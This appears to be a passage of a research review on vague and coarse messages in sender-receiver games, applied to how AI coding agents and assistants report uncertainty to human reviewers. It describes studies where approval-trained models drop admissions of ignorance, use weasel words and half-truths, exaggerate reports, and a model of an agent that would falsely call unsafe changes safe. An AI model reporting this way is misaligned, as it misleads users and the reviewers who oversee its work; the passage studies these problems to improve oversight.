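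Senders gained the most from free text. At the larger bias, they earned about $1.16 more per round, while receivers gained $0.14, which was not statistically significant. At the smaller bias, both gained a little under $0.40, but neither gain was significant. Unlike the builder and the owner, these players didn't have to gain equally, because their losses were proportional to distance rather than to its square and many receivers were far from responding optimally.

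Minozzi and Woon suggest that exact statements may carry more weight when the sender could have been vague. The numbers senders typed were indeed closer to the target than those they chose on the slider, by about 26 points at the larger bias. This resembles Wood's finding that high exact messages became more accurate once senders could use ranges. But senders can do much more with free text than be vague. Some pleaded that they were honest or proposed to share the gains fairly, and such appeals may have built trust that senders can't build with a slider.

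### What a few dozen students can show

All of these experiments are small, and nearly all of the participants were students playing for modest sums. They are still enough to show that some listeners take the middle of a range at face value, because Deversi and colleagues found a distinct group who kept doing so when it cost them money. But the group's 43% share of receivers in a Munich laboratory is weak evidence of its share among people choosing a college or a mortgage.

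Comparisons between versions of a game are also more fragile than the number of participants suggests. In the experiment by Serra-Garcia and colleagues, the students in each version played in four groups of eight. People in the same group influence one another, so each version provides only four independent observations. The reported p-value for the fall in false claims of a high value is 0.020, the lowest the test can give when comparing four groups with four. Such claims were therefore more common in every group with exact messages than in any group with coarse ones.

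The total payoff varied so much between the groups with coarse messages that a true difference of ten percentage points in either direction would fit the data. The evidence that coarse messages left cooperation unchanged is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they reduced lying.

Deversi and colleagues argue that marketers and lawyers choose their words more skilfully than the students in their experiment did. The receivers in Munich also learned the truth immediately after each claim, which people outside the laboratory seldom do. Both differences suggest that coarse but true statements mislead people more in practice than in the experiment.

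### Words with no fixed meaning

A few experimenters have tested words that are vague in the ordinary sense. According to Serra-Garcia and colleagues, Agranov and Schotter compared words like "high" with ranges like "between 0 and 2" in a game where players had to coordinate. Both worked about equally well when there were only a few vague words, but players did worse when there were many. This is some evidence that coarse messages can stand in for vague words in simple games.

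In *Vagueness, Ambiguity, and the Cost of Mutual Understanding*, Erev, Wallsten and Neal (1991) studied situations where a group does badly if everyone makes the same choice. Suppose all drivers hear that the main road has a 70% chance of being blocked. They may all take the side road and block that instead. If they hear that the main road will "probably" be blocked, they will interpret the word in different ways, and some will stay on the main road. Erev and his co-authors found that people used vague wording more often when it benefited the group. According to Ting and Wallsten's *Learning to communicate risk information in groups* (2008), the forecasters in that experiment learned to choose between words and numbers based on which earned the group more money. In Ting and Wallsten's own experiment, forecasters learned this faster in smaller groups.

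Of these experiments, this one comes closest to relying on noise, because the benefit depends on listeners understanding the same word differently, which the speaker can't control. But the forecaster isn't biased, and the noise doesn't make her more believable. It helps because the listeners' interests conflict with one another. When nobody's interests conflict, vague words seem to have no such advantage. *The utility of vagueness*, which reports the fourth in a series of experiments on cooperative communication, attributes the benefits of vague terms to other features that tend to accompany them.

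Vague language can also help two people at the expense of a third. In *What happens in vagueness* (2025), participants played a game in which a schemer and an accomplice could coordinate to take money from a mark, sometimes while a cop was watching. When the cop was there, the schemer was more likely to send the accomplice the message "Some things are better left unsaid", which usually persuaded the accomplice to join. In a second experiment, schemers wrote their own messages, which were vaguer when the cop was watching and again recruited accomplices effectively.

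The schemer is vague because somebody else is listening, much as in Pinker, Nowak and Lee's account of indirect speech. The accomplice would believe her without the vagueness, since they both stand to gain from the plan. The average losses used so far to compare languages count only the sender and the receiver, here the schemer and the accomplice. By that measure the vague message is an improvement, even though the money comes from the mark.

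## Hedged and imprecise reports by AI systems

A coding agent changes a program and tells a human reviewer whether the change is safe, and the reviewer then decides how widely to release it. The agent has information the reviewer lacks, such as test results and unread code, so the agent is a sender and the reviewer is a receiver. If training rewarded the agent for getting approval, it may be a biased sender. "Bias" here refers only to what training rewarded, so the game-theoretic models can apply whether or not an AI system has anything like wishes.

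### Four kinds of hedge

| Kind of hedge | Example | Vague in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | "This change is 95% likely to be safe." | No, it is precise |
| Range | "Between one and four tests may fail." | No, it is coarse |
| Verbal qualifier | "This change is probably safe." | Yes, because "probably" has borderline cases |
| Evasion | "Changes like this always need care." | No, it fits every change and so tells the reviewer nothing |

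"I don't know" can belong to more than one row. If the agent says it whenever its confidence is below 75%, and the reviewer knows this, the message is coarse. If he doesn't know the threshold, the message is vague to him.

The label "weasel words" also covers more than one kind of imprecision. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) apply it to qualifiers that dodge firm statements, as in "Studies suggest our product may help improve results in some cases." This sentence is very coarse, but hardly anything in it is vague. A single case makes "some cases" true, and "may" rules out almost nothing. Their example "Many experts say" is vague as well as coarse, since nobody has fixed how many experts count as many.

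### Whether the hedges track uncertainty

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. These probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers given a probability of 80% are correct. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found good calibration in the largest models it tested, although calibration depended on the question's format. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that the two models it tested tended to be overconfident on multiple-choice questions.

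A model can have such information about its own accuracy without expressing it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. None of the answers expressed uncertainty, although the disagreement between them was a clear sign of it.

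Liang and colleagues tested this more systematically with a simulated shop assistant. A customer asks for a product with a certain feature. The assistant's information shows that the cheapest product has the feature, shows that it doesn't, or is inconclusive. The researchers compared a small open model, Llama-3-8b, before and after training it to satisfy users, and had another language model classify its claims about the product.

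| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature, before → after | Said it was uncertain, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% |

After training, the assistant almost stopped admitting that it didn't know. The researchers estimated its internal beliefs from the probabilities it assigned when they asked the same question in multiple-choice form. They concluded that the link between those beliefs and its claims had weakened, but that it had not become more confused about the products.

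The models in this experiment are small and old by the standards of 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The experiment does show that training can remove a hedge without removing the information behind it. It does not show whether current models use "probably" and "almost certainly" for different levels of confidence.

### How people read the answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* compared language models' confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who read the answers and accompanying explanations. The readers' confidence was much further from the models' accuracy than the models' own confidence was. For multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated the models' accuracy. Readers couldn't tell from the standard explanations which answers were likely to be correct.

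So the models had information about their reliability that their prose did not convey. A stated probability might have conveyed more of it, but this is an inference from the size of the gap.

Liang and colleagues also measured how good people's purchases were when they relied on the shop assistant. They estimated how much worse the purchases were when an answer contained each of several kinds of misleading language.

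| Language in the answer | Change in value of the purchase, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Weasel words | −0.15 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Unsupported claims | −0.58 | −0.53 |
| Half-truths | −0.49 | −0.89 |

A half-truth here is a true statement that misleads by leaving something out, such as praise for a fund's past returns that doesn't mention its risks. Half-truths were associated with much worse purchases than weasel words were, especially after training. This may be because customers can recognize a hedge like "may help in some cases" but can't see what a half-truth omits. The regression doesn't test this explanation, and answers with weasel words may differ from other answers in unmeasured ways.

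People also disagree about which answers contain weasel words, so counts of them are rough. When 1,500 participants in two studies labelled answers, their agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The language model that labelled the answers for the main results matched the majority of people 70% to 90% of the time.

### What training rewards

Kalai and colleagues attribute overconfident answers to how developers test models. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess that is right with probability $p$ earns $p$ points on average, so guessing scores better than "I don't know" whenever $p$ is above zero. Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, in which a software patch either passes its tests or fails. The tenth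 gave partial credit.

When a question asks for a date, a strict grader also gives no points for a coarse answer like "sometime in autumn," even though it may be true and is more honest than an invented date.

The proposed remedy is to print a confidence threshold, $t$, in the instructions and to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. A guess is then worth more than "I don't know" if

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0,$$

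which holds exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. Suppose the threshold is 0.75, so that a wrong answer costs three points. (The paper lists two points for this threshold, but its formula gives three.) A coding agent that is 60% sure of a patch would earn 0.6 points on average by submitting it under ordinary grading. Under the new rule it would lose 0.6 points on average, so it does better to say that it doesn't know. Since everyone knows the threshold, "I don't know" becomes a precise message, meaning "less than 75% sure".

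The mathematics is simple and correct, but Kalai and colleagues don't show experimentally how much of the overconfidence in current models comes from such tests, or how much new grading would reduce it.

Ratings by users create a different incentive. In the shop experiment, more than 80% of the answers received the highest satisfaction score after training. Weasel words became 26.8% more common in the shop and nearly 10% more common in each of two other sets of tasks. The same training also removed admissions of ignorance. Both changes make sense if customers dislike hearing "I don't know" but don't mind a cheerful answer qualified with "may".

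Tests with one right answer reward a definite guess over an honest hedge. Satisfaction ratings don't favour honest hedging either, because they reward any answer that pleases the rater, whether definite or vague.

### Language models with a stated bias

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, put language models in the position of the builder. Each model received a number between 0 and 1, along with its own bias and the payoff rule, and wrote a short message. The receiver was a statistical procedure that learned to predict the number from the message. The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and collected 39,569 messages.

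The scores measure how much of the uncertainty about the number a message removed, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The averages leave out one model, Llama-3.3-70B, because 16.4% of its messages broke the required format.

| Bias | Number of intervals in the best precise equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
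| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models typically reported the true number plus their bias, rather than a coarse or vague message. With a bias of 0.12 and a true number of 0.40, the message would be "0.52". A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the true number. At this bias, the sender's typical loss was about 0.016, compared with 0.050 in the best precise equilibrium, so both parties do better with these exaggerated messages than with the coarse ones that theory prescribes.

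Even a receiver who took the number at face value would lose only 0.0144, compared with 0.035 in the equilibrium. His estimate would be 0.12 too high every time.

This behaviour isn't an equilibrium, because once the receiver subtracts the bias, the sender gains by adding more, as the builder would. The models didn't take this second step, and it made little difference whether the instructions stressed honesty or payoff. But the researchers only described the payoffs in a prompt and didn't reward the models for influencing the receiver. A model trained on such payoffs might well learn to exaggerate further.

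Some of the models could also play the equilibrium when told how many intervals the best one has. Models built for extended reasoning then named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the case, while the other models did so in at most 0.5%. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models have the strategic ability but don't use it unless asked.

The study also shows that a receiver can easily misread precise messages. The original procedure extracted the first number from each message, so it treated "Interval 7" as 7 and "between 0.51 and 0.74" as 0.51. With the hint and a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 named the correct one of seven intervals in 80% of its messages, but the procedure's results indicated that the model was distinguishing only two. Correcting the procedure raised the information score from 0.17 to 0.54.

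Language models also reveal too much in a game where vagueness would help them. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025) used a party game in which a group has to identify an impostor, called the chameleon, without giving away a secret. The models usually identified the impostor but lost because their messages disclosed too much. This tendency is not fixed, since instructing the models to conceal more made them do so, and directly altering their internal states increased the concealment further.

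Liang and colleagues found that models used more weasel words when told to serve both the user and an institution with its own interests. The increase was 13.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This fits Blume and Board's prediction that bias increases vagueness. However, unsupported claims rose by more, 26.7% for the same model, and the prompt didn't specify how large the conflict of interest was. The result is therefore better evidence that conflict makes models less truthful in general than that it makes them strategically vague.

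### Algorithms that learn what to say

Theorists have also studied much simpler programs, which start without any language and learn from payoffs. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) simulated two such programs, a sender and a receiver, in a version of the builder's game with six states: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. For each state, the sender keeps a running estimate of each message's payoff. It usually sends the message with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another, less often over time. The receiver learns in the same way which action to take after each message.

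In 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias, the two programs settled on an equilibrium at nearly every level. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, this was the most or second most informative equilibrium. Above 0.3, only a pooling equilibrium is possible. The senders nearly always learned to divide the states into intervals, so conflict made their language coarse, as Crawford and Sobel predict, but not vague.

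In one variation, where low states were more likely than high ones, the receiver sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the sender, and the sender did better. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation, but they suspect that ties between the receiver's best actions are involved.

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, change two features of this set-up. Their receiver doesn't have to learn, because it always knows the sender's current strategy and responds optimally, and their sender never completely stops experimenting. They prove that a sender whose bias is more than negligible never settles on an equilibrium.

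In their simulations with 21 states and biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender used the same message for all the highest states. Each lower state had nearly its own message, but the sender kept finding that it did better by using the message for a slightly higher state. The messages therefore shifted to mean lower states, so that a message that once stood for 0.4 came to cover 0.35 as well. Eventually the sender stopped using the message for the lowest state. The receiver then treated that message as an accident and responded with a middling action, which made it attractive to the sender for states near the middle, and the cycle began again.

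This shifting language was more informative than the best precise equilibrium, and both parties had higher average payoffs. At any moment the receiver knows exactly how the sender is using each message, so the language isn't vague to the receiver, and vagueness doesn't explain the gains. The language would become unclear to a receiver that was slow to notice the changes, and Calvano and colleagues conjecture that communication would then be less informative.

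Experimentation also works like noise in these simulations. When the sender had no bias, it made communication slightly worse, which agrees with Lipman's result that noise can't help when interests coincide. Because any message may be an experiment, the receiver responds cautiously, and the sender exaggerates to compensate. The outcome was still at least 98% as good as under full honesty.

The two studies differ mainly in how quickly the receiver adapts and whether experimentation dies out. The situation of a reviewer who works with an agent that developers retrain every few months probably falls between the two. Both studies use programs that store a table of payoffs, so they provide evidence about the incentives that learning creates but very little about how a large language model would respond to those incentives.

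### A coding agent that gains from approval

The following example applies Blume and Board's two-type model to the coding agent. It is a calculation, and none of the experiments above tested it.

Let $t$ be 1 if the change is safe and 0 if it isn't. The reviewer starts out 75% sure it is safe, so $\theta=\tfrac34$. He chooses the share $a$ of users who receive it, from 0 to 1, and his loss is $(a-t)^2$. He therefore loses 1 if he releases an unsafe change to everyone or withholds a safe one from everyone.

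Suppose the agent's reward has two parts. It shares the reviewer's loss, and it also receives a bonus of $2b$ for a full release, or a proportionate part of that for a partial one. Then

$$-(a-t)^2+2ba=-(a-t-b)^2+b^2+2bt.$$

The last two terms don't depend on what the reviewer does, so this agent behaves exactly like a sender with a bias of $b$. A bias of 0 means no bonus, a bias of 0.4 means a bonus of 0.8 for full release, and a bias of 0.6 means a bonus of 1.2.

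Suppose first that the reviewer clearly hears the agent say either "safe" or "unsafe". If the change is unsafe and the agent says so, the reviewer releases nothing and the agent gets 0. If the agent says "safe" and the reviewer believes it, the agent loses 1 for the harm but collects the bonus. With a bias of 0.4, its net payoff from lying is −0.2, so it does better to be honest. With a bias of 0.6, the net payoff is +0.2, so it would call every change safe. The reviewer would then ignore its reports and release every change to 75% of users.

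With the noise from Blume and Board's main example, the reviewer's average losses are the same as the owner's in the case with two kinds of roof. Noise raises his loss from zero to 0.092 at biases of 0 and 0.4. It helps only at 0.6, and only a little. There, unsafe changes go to 63% of users on average and safe ones to 79%, instead of 75% for both.

But the reviewer has better options than noise. If he can reduce the bonus from 1.2 to just below 1, the agent reports honestly and the reviewer's loss falls to zero. He could also leave the bonus alone and penalise false reports. The agent gains only 0.2 by calling an unsafe change safe, so an expected penalty above 0.2 is enough to deter it from lying. If one false report in four is detected and the penalty for each is 1, the expected penalty is 0.25.

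Noise can't make reports informative if the agent's reward depends on approval alone. Such an agent bears none of the harm, so it is like a builder with a bias of 1 or more. Noise helps only if the bonus is between 1 and 1.5 times the harm from fully releasing an unsafe change, and nothing suggests that typical training would produce a reward in this narrow range.

### Whether the conditions hold

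The gain from noise at a bias of 0.6 also requires the reviewer to know the bias, which would be hard to learn. The model that Liang and colleagues trained behaved very differently after training, so experience with one version of an agent may not carry over to the next. But the models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested exaggerated by a constant amount under several instructions. An agent like that would be easy to correct if somebody could compare its past reports with the facts.

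The agent must also be unable to avoid the noise. Readers differ in what they take "probably" to mean, and the agent can't control that. But it can avoid the noise if it is free to write "99.9%" instead, attach a list of passed tests, or repeat the claim in a code comment. Condorelli and Furlan mention bidders in radio spectrum auctions who communicated through the last digits of their bids, which suggests that a sender with a motive may find channels that nobody intended.

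With software, unlike in conversation, the reviewer's own system could garble the reports before he sees them, for instance by replacing one in twelve with a random message. At a bias of 0.6, this noise would reduce his loss to 0.05, as in the earlier example with the builder. But he would have to close off every other channel and give up asking follow-up questions. A reviewer with that much control over the agent could probably change its reward or test the code himself.

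The last condition is that the reviewer discounts what he reads by the right amount. Evidence on human readers gives some reason to doubt that he would. In the example, suppose he allows for the noise but overlooks the bias, so he expects a report of 0 when a change is unsafe. With a bias of 0.6, the agent would then do best to report about 0.56.

| Average loss at a bias of 0.6 | Clear reports | Noisy reports |
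|---|---|---|
| Reviewer allows for the bias | 0.188 | 0.158 |
| Reviewer overlooks the bias | 0.250 | 0.176 |

The gullible reviewer's mistake raises his loss in both columns, but more when reports are clear, because he then believes every "safe" completely and releases every unsafe change to everyone. Noisy reports make him cautious even though he doesn't know the agent is biased, so he gains more from noise than a careful reviewer does. He would gain even more from learning about the bias, since he could then ignore the agent or change its reward.

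### Demanding precise reports

These calculations favour precise, checkable reports from coding agents. Noise is useful only within a narrow range of biases, and the people who deploy an agent can often change its reward or check its claims, neither of which the builder's customer can do very easily.

Precise reports are also easier to audit. If an agent says "95% likely to be safe" about each of 200 changes, about 10 should turn out to be unsafe, so if 30 do, its claims were overconfident. To run the same check on "should be fine", an auditor must first decide what probability it means. Kalai and colleagues propose a similar audit for tests with stated thresholds, in which an examiner varies the threshold and checks whether the model withholds the answers it should.

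A sender whose statements can be checked can still leave things out. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) ran tournaments between five language models in simulated recruitment, insurance claims and used-car sales. A sender described a candidate, a claim or a car, and a receiver could pay to check some of the statements, up to a limit. Senders incurred a penalty if a fully reliable check contradicted them. As the researchers varied how much could be checked, senders shifted among inventing, exaggerating and omitting facts.

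The penalty by itself makes omission more attractive than a lie, so a rule that only punishes false statements is likely to produce half-truths. These did the most damage in the shop experiment. The reviewer can limit the problem by specifying what a report has to contain, such as the number of tests run, the number that failed and the parts of the code that no test covers. A blank space in such a report is then visible. (This is how exact disclosure works in the experiment by Deversi and colleagues, except that their senders could stay silent at no cost.)

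Mahmud and colleagues also found that the models that did best as senders often did worse as receivers, so an agent that writes persuasive reports isn't necessarily a good choice to review another agent's. Receivers became harder to mislead when the researchers gave them a written summary of what had worked in earlier rounds.

### Tolerating imprecise ones

Demanding precision can also backfire, because an agent that has to give a figure will give one even when it has no basis for it, as the invented birthdays illustrate. "Sometime in autumn" would have been a better answer than any of the three dates. The reviewer should therefore accept a range or "I don't know" and make sure the agent's reward doesn't penalize either answer.

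The case for words like "probably" is weaker than the case for coarse reports and stated uncertainty, and depends mainly on convenience. Kalai and colleagues remark that probabilities can sound unnatural, as in the claim to be 1/365 certain of somebody's birthday. Many judgments about code, such as whether a design will be hard to maintain, have no clear test that would later show whether a figure was right. For these, a vague word may convey everything the agent knows. A manager can also infer something about the likely spread from "around two weeks of work", as Égré and colleagues showed for estimates of the number of guests at a party.

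A conflict of interest may be another reason to let an AI agent answer with a range when nobody can check its claim. In Wood's experiment, people exaggerated less when they could use ranges. If language models responded in the same way, a reviewer who insisted on a single figure would get a more inflated one. The models in *Truthful AI Advisors* show no sign of this, since they gave exact, slightly inflated numbers even though they were free to write anything. But training that rewarded approval might change that, and Wood's result would then support allowing ranges.
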